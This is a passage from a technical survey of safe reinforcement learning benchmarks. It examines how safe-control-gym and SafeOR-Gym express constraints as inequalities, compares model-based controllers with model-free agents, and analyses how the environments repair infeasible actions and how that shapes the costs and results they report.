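The experiments test only limits on expected cost. A method that limits cost in the worst episodes or at every step does not score higher in CRAX for doing so, and would probably get a lower return than a less cautious method.

Tomilin and colleagues define a cost limit that has to hold from every state, but their evaluation averages cost over episodes. Suppose a robot on Goal has an expected cost of 15 in nine layouts out of ten, and of 105 in the tenth, where hazards surround its starting point. The average is 24, so the robot counts as safe in the evaluation. It is unsafe by the definition, because its expected cost in the tenth layout is more than four times the limit. Finding such layouts would require running each one many times and reporting the worst, a task well suited to CRAX's speed of a million steps per second.

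## Constraints written as inequalities: safe-control-gym and SafeOR-Gym

The suites safe-control-gym and SafeOR-Gym supply equations for how a system behaves and where its safety limits lie, whereas an agent in CRAX has to learn both by trial and error. Engineers usually start with such equations when they design a drone controller or plan a power grid's output. Including them with the environment lets researchers compare reinforcement learning with methods that calculate a safe decision in advance.

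*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall et al., 2021) offers three small systems: a cart that balances a pole, a drone that only moves up and down, and a drone that flies in a vertical plane. In each, a controller has to hold the system still or make it follow a path. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi et al., 2025) turns nine industrial planning problems into environments with cost signals.

### One constraint on the cart-pole

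The cart has a pole hinged to its top and runs along a straight track. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position $x$ and speed $\dot x$, and the pole's tilt $\theta$ and rate of rotation $\dot\theta$. In safe-control-gym, a constraint is a function of the state and action whose value must be at most zero at every step.

In the suite's example configuration, the tilt must stay within 0.3 radians of vertical, or about 17 degrees. As inequalities, this is

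$$\theta - 0.3 \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -0.3 - \theta \le 0.$$

The same configuration limits the position to 1, the speed to 0.2 and the rate of rotation to 0.05 in either direction. Together with the angle limits, these make eight inequalities. Suppose a step ends in the state (0.4, 0.1, 0.34, 0.02). The four upper limits evaluate to −0.6, −0.1, 0.04 and −0.03, and the four lower limits all evaluate to negative numbers. The environment returns these values in the `info` dictionary at every step. The one positive value means that the pole has exceeded its upper angle limit by 0.04, and a researcher can turn it into an indicator cost or a graded one.

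Each inequality must hold on every step, so there is no budget of 25 unsafe steps. Yuan and colleagues still report an average, the fraction of time that a controller violates a constraint.

The example configuration also adds random noise to the observations, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which equals the limit on the rate of rotation. If the noise affects all four readings equally, a motionless pole appears to break that limit on about 32% of steps. A controller that treated each reading as exact would try to correct violations that never happened.

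### What the equations add

At the start of each episode, the environment hands over the equations of motion, the task's objective and the constraints in symbolic form, so a program can differentiate them or solve them. For a pole that is tilted but momentarily not rotating, the equation in Yuan and colleagues reduces to

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - \dfrac{F\cos\theta}{m_c+m_p}}{l\left(\dfrac{4}{3} - \dfrac{m_p\cos^2\theta}{m_c+m_p}\right)},$$

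where $F$ is the force on the cart, $m_c$ and $m_p$ are the masses of cart and pole, $l$ is half the pole's length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The pole stops tipping when the numerator is zero, which requires a force of $(m_c+m_p)\,g\tan\theta$. If the cart and pole weigh 1.1 kilograms together, that is 3.3 newtons at the 0.3 limit.

Now suppose the motor can deliver only 2 newtons, enough to hold the pole at tilts up to 0.18. A pole at rest at 0.2 still satisfies the constraint, which evaluates to −0.1, but no permitted force can stop it from falling past the limit of 0.3. A controller with the equations of motion can calculate the 0.18 threshold. A model-free agent, which learns without those equations, has to let the pole fall many times to find it.

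Such a calculation guarantees safety only if the designer knows enough about the real system. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review by the same research group, distinguishes methods that encourage a system to meet its constraints, methods that meet them with a stated probability, and methods that always meet them. Constrained reinforcement learning mostly falls into the first and weakest class. Some controllers always meet their constraints, but only if the designer can state in advance how far the real system may differ from the model.

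### Controllers with a model and agents without one

Yuan and colleagues compared methods from control and reinforcement learning on the cart-pole and on the drone that moves in two dimensions. The simplest was the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which sets the action in proportion to the current error. Model predictive control (MPC) uses the system's equations to plan a short sequence of actions that respects the constraints, carries out the first action, then plans again. GP-MPC, a version of MPC, also learns from data how the real system differs from those equations, and stays further from the limits when its predictions are uncertain. The ordinary reinforcement learning methods were PPO and SAC.

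GP-MPC started with a model that overestimated the physical parameters by 150%. Even so, PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match GP-MPC's untrained performance, and GP-MPC reached its best performance with a tenth of that data or less. After training, its path on the cart-pole closely matched that of an LQR with the true parameters.

At 50 actions per second, 1,000 seconds is 50,000 actions. The simulator runs them in about 45 seconds on a laptop, so the saving matters mainly for training on a real machine. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the saving to the prior model, which seems right. The comparison therefore measures how much a rough model helps, more than which learning method is better. The model's errors are also convenient, because its equations have the right form and only the numbers in them are wrong. A real drone near the ground flies through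 air that it has disturbed, and no value for the mass in these equations would reproduce that effect.

For safety on the cart-pole, Yuan and colleagues compared GP-MPC with three other methods:

- Plain PPO has no knowledge of the constraints.
- PPO with a safety layer uses a network, trained beforehand, that predicts how an action will change each constraint. It replaces an action that looks unsafe with the nearest one that looks safe.
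- A control barrier function does a similar job with the equations of motion. It changes an action just enough to keep the state inside a set from which the system can remain safe.

GP-MPC and the barrier function needed far fewer examples than the safety layer to reduce violations, although all three ended at a similar level. Plain PPO also broke the limits less often as it trained, but it never matched GP-MPC or the barrier function. It probably improved because an agent that balances the pole well keeps all four numbers small, so the same behavior is both rewarded and safe, as it is for a trained agent in Island Navigation.

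In another test, following the path conflicts with staying within the limits because the path leaves the permitted area. If the path were a circle with a radius of 1 meter and the drone had to stay within 0.8 meters of the center horizontally, a drone that followed it perfectly would violate the constraint for 41% of every lap. GP-MPC stayed within the limits but followed the path less closely. PPO with a safety layer had difficulty balancing the two aims. MPC with a linear model also plans with constraints, but it kept to the limits less well than GP-MPC because its parameters were overestimated and it had no way to correct them.

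### Disturbance tests

The researcher can switch on disturbances one at a time. The suite can randomize the starting state, the masses and the pole's length. It can also add steady noise, a sudden step or a brief impulse to the actions or observations, and apply an outside force to the robot, which may come from a second agent that learns to disrupt the controller. The symbolic equations leave out all of these disturbances, so the researcher knows exactly how the controller's model differs from the simulated system.

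Yuan and colleagues changed the pole's length and, separately, added noise to the force on the cart. In the equation above, the angular acceleration of a pole at rest is inversely proportional to its length, so a pole half as long starts to tip twice as fast. LQR and GP-MPC appeared more robust to a changed length than the model-free agents. Training PPO on poles of random length made it more robust. RAP, an agent trained against adversaries that disturbed its actions, performed well with noisy actions but less well with a changed pole.

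The model-based controllers had no comparable advantage against noise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that GP-MPC may have performed worse because it acted less often to save computing time, which gave noise longer to build up between corrections.

The RAP result shows that an agent called "robust" can learn to withstand one kind of disturbance and remain fragile to another. An experiment that applies all the disturbances at once would hide this. Random obstacle layouts, as in Safety Gym, change the scene but not the robot's mass or motors.

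### The same cart-pole with different limits

Researchers still use the suite, but they write their own constraints. In *Fuz-RL* (2026), the pole must stay within 0.2 radians of vertical while an outside force, up to half as strong as the agent's, pushes the cart. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cart must stay within 0.2 meters of the center, and the drone must stay above a minimum height. Because the constraints differ, violation rates from the two papers are not directly comparable, even though both use the same benchmark.

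Writing the limit as an inequality at least makes the difference visible, and it can also settle an ambiguity. *Fuz-RL* gives the drone's permitted heights in its text as −0.5 to 1.5, but the accompanying inequalities, $z - 0.5 > 0$ and $1.5 - z > 0$, permit only 0.5 to 1.5.

### One hour of a power plant

SafeOR-Gym takes its problems from operations research, the study of planning and scheduling with mathematics. They include ordering stock for a supply chain, blending liquids, expanding a power grid and scheduling maintenance. The suite integrates with OmniSafe, so existing constrained algorithms run on it without changes.

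In the unit commitment problem, the agent decides for each hour of a day which generators run and how much power each produces. A generator must stay on for a minimum time after it starts and off for a minimum time after it stops, and its output can change only by a limited amount each hour. Suppose a generator started two hours ago and now produces 100 megawatts. It must run for at least four hours, and its output may fall by at most 40 megawatts an hour. Demand is dropping, so the agent decides to switch the generator off, and the output part of the action is set to the minimum of 50 megawatts.

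The environment checks the switch first. The generator has been on for too short a time, so the environment changes the decision back to "on". The output setting would have had no effect if the generator had stopped, but now it matters. A fall from 100 to 50 is 10 megawatts too steep, so the environment sets the output to 60. With the formulas of Ramanujam and colleagues, the cost for this hour is

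$$P \cdot 1 + P \cdot 10 = 11P,$$

where $P$ is a penalty factor. The $1$ counts the forbidden switch and the $10$ is the excess in megawatts. The reward is minus the expense of producing 60 megawatts, with further deductions for starting generators, for unmet demand and for too little reserve.

The generator never breaks a limit, because the environment repairs each decision before simulating it. The cost measures how much the environment corrects, as the clipping cost does on Swimmer and Hopper. Repairing the decision before submitting it would likewise remove most of the cost.

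The formula also adds a count to a number of megawatts, so an attempt to switch off a generator that must stay on has the same cost as exceeding the permitted change by one megawatt. This weighting seems odd if frequent switching wears the machine out.

In the unit commitment problem, a power shortage lowers the reward but has no cost. Ramanujam and colleagues reserve costs for hard physical limits and safety-critical requirements, and handle failures such as late deliveries through the reward. But in their grid expansion problem, unmet demand does have a cost. An algorithm that leaves demand unmet can therefore count as perfectly safe in unit commitment, even though this would be a violation in grid expansion. P3O finished unit commitment with a cost of zero and an expense 2.8 times the lowest possible, and unmet demand is one plausible reason.

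### Three ways to repair a decision

The blending problem lets the user choose how to repair an infeasible action. Suppose a tank holds 10 units of a liquid and the agent buys 5 more, then tries to send 12 units to one blender and 8 to another. These transfers total 20 units, which is 5 more than the tank can supply.

| Repair mode | Sent to the two blenders | Left in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the flows down in proportion | 9 and 6 | 0 |
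| Cancel the flows | 0 and 0 | 15 |
| No repair | 12 and 8 | 0 |

All three modes add the same cost for this violation, because Ramanujam and colleagues calculate it from the original decision, but the agent learns from different outcomes. Proportional scaling carries out nearly all of the decision, and cancellation carries out none of it. Without a repair, the environment lets 20 units leave the tank and then resets its level to zero, which creates 5 extra units. An agent could then increase its reward by selling liquid that it never bought, with only the cost signal to discourage it.

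### Problems solved and unsolved

Most of the problems are small enough and specified fully enough for Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, to find the best plan that satisfies every constraint. The robot suites in the earlier sections have no comparable optimal solution for their harder tasks.

Ramanujam and colleagues tested five constrained algorithms in 2025, and their 2026 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* covers eight. They count a problem as solved to a reasonable standard if an algorithm's return is within 35% of the optimum and its cost is low. The table shows the policy with the highest return among those with a cost below 25, or the lowest-cost policy if none met that threshold.

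| Problem | Optimal return | Learned policy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor maintenance | −1,222 | −1,273 (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 19.9 |
| Unit commitment | −197,258 | −218,334 (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 9.2 |
| Grid expansion | −268 | −298 (CRPO) | 0 |
| Grid batteries | −54,173 | −68,691 (SAC-Lagrangian) | 0.03 |
| Inventory | 11,266 | 7,599 (CRPO) | 0 |
| Blending | 1,800 | 0.01 (FOCOPS) | 180 |
| Batch production | 364 | −12 (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 71 |
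| Batch production with a choice of machines | 364 | −11 (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 71 |

The gap is 4% for maintenance, 11% for unit commitment and grid expansion, 27% for the batteries and 33% for inventory. In 2025, the battery problem counted as unsolved because the best of the original five algorithms was 67% worse than the optimum. SAC-Lagrangian, added later, now meets the standard for that problem. The last three problems in the table are still far from solved.

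A ninth does too. It schedules a plant that separates air into nitrogen, oxygen and argon, and its lowest cost was 11,748. The agents first produced too much and overfilled the tanks. Those that learned to avoid this then began to miss deliveries, while those that kept overfilling the tanks rarely missed one because they had excess stock.

A reference solution can show that a return is too high to be achieved within the constraints. On grid expansion, DDPG-Lagrangian had a return of −19, compared with another return of −298. The best possible return for a plan that meets the constraints is −268, so DDPG-Lagrangian must have violated them. The agent had saved money by building almost nothing, and its cost was 689,140.

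The 35% standard is also generous, because a learned policy that counts as reasonable on the inventory problem would still be a poor choice for a warehouse. Ramanujam and colleagues tried a textbook rule that orders a fixed amount whenever the stock on hand and on order falls to a set level. Its return was 10,949, within 3% of the optimum and 44% more than that of the best learned policy. They don't list the rule's cost, so the comparison covers only the return.

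The algorithms rank differently in SafeOR-Gym than in Safety Gym. CPO stayed above the cost threshold in almost every Safety Gym environment, but its cost was 7 or less in five of the SafeOR-Gym settings, including unit commitment and inventory. An algorithm's results on robot tasks don't seem to predict much about its results on planning problems.

### Exact equalities and discrete choices

A robot that has to avoid a hazard can keep a margin, driving a little further from the edge so that it remains safe even if its movements are slightly random. An equality constraint allows no margin, because any deviation violates it.

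In the blending problem, for example, a blender must not fill and empty in the same period, so one of the two flows has to be zero, within a tiny tolerance. The agent sets each flow with a number from −1 to 1, where −1 closes the valve, and the environment clips anything lower to −1. If the policy adds symmetric noise to an average setting of exactly −1, the valve is fully closed only half of the time. With two outlets, both are closed a quarter of the time. The agent can do better only by moving the average well below −1.

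When a blender breaks the filling rule, the repair cancels all of its outflow, so no finished product reaches the storage tanks. This would explain why most of the algorithms earned almost nothing. During training, CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian reduced their inventory violations to zero, while their violations of the filling rule rose and settled at a high level. The algorithms receive only the total cost, so fewer violations of one constraint can hide more violations of another.

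Designers can sometimes remove an equality by building it into the action. In the air separation problem, the agent mixes known operating patterns, and the weights have to add up to 1. The environment divides the weights by their sum, so proposals of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.6 and 0.4. In the battery problem, supply has to balance demand at every point of the grid, and extra generation covers any shortfall but reduces the reward. Six of the eight algorithms finished that problem with a cost of 0.05 or less. An equality can thus be easy or nearly impossible for an agent to satisfy, depending on how the environment presents it.

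Discrete choices are also difficult to learn. The environment rounds the agent's output for maintaining a compressor, a number between 0 and 1, so changing it from 0.2 to 0.4 has no effect, while changing it from 0.49 to 0.51 stops the machine for days. Choosing the output randomly helps, because a slightly higher average makes maintenance slightly more likely, and the expected return then changes smoothly. But the agent still has to connect a single switch with consequences that arrive much later. The number of combinations is also very large. Five generators over 24 hours have $2^{120}$ possible on-off schedules, most of which violate some minimum running time.

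Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do poorly with discrete variables and with nonlinear constraints such as those of blending. Their results only partly support the claim about discrete variables. Unit commitment, grid expansion and maintenance all require the agent to make explicit yes-or-no or whole-number choices, but algorithms solved all three. In the unsolved problems, the agent's outputs are continuous quantities. The difficulty seems to come more from decisions that depend tightly on one another, such as those about batches that need the same machine and each other's products.

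The interface may add to the cost. In SafeOR-Gym's batch problems, the environment converts the agent's output into a batch size between the minimum and maximum, unless the output is very close to zero. When the minimum is above zero, the agent therefore has little chance of leaving a busy machine alone. If it proposes a batch for that machine, the environment cancels the batch and adds a cost for the correction. Four algorithms finished the simpler batch problem with a cost of exactly 71, which looks like a lower limit. Gurobi's solution proves that a plan without violations exists, but the agent may not be able to express that plan through the interface.

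### What a written model leaves out

Constraints in these suites cover only what someone has specified. The drone in safe-control-gym flies through an empty plane and receives its position as numbers. A minimum height would protect a person below only if that person were shorter than the limit. An agent that satisfies every inequality has done so in a simulation without cameras, passers-by or broken sensors, except for any faults the researcher switches on.

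The planning problems also assume that the planner knows much about the future. In the battery problem, it knows hourly demand and every scheduled line closure in advance. In the basic maintenance problem, each compressor fails after a fixed number of days. A second version draws the failure time at random from three consecutive days, and TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rose only from 19.9 to 21.4. This result is encouraging, but a three-day range adds little uncertainty.

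The exact solver also limits what the benchmark can test. Ramanujam and colleagues argue for learning in unit commitment because real power systems are so large that an exact solution can take too long when forecasts keep changing. Their test case has five generators, few enough for Gurobi to find the best schedule. TRPO-Lagrangian fell 11% short of that schedule after 4.4 hours of training. A learned policy might be useful on a grid too large to solve exactly, but there would be no known optimum to compare it with.
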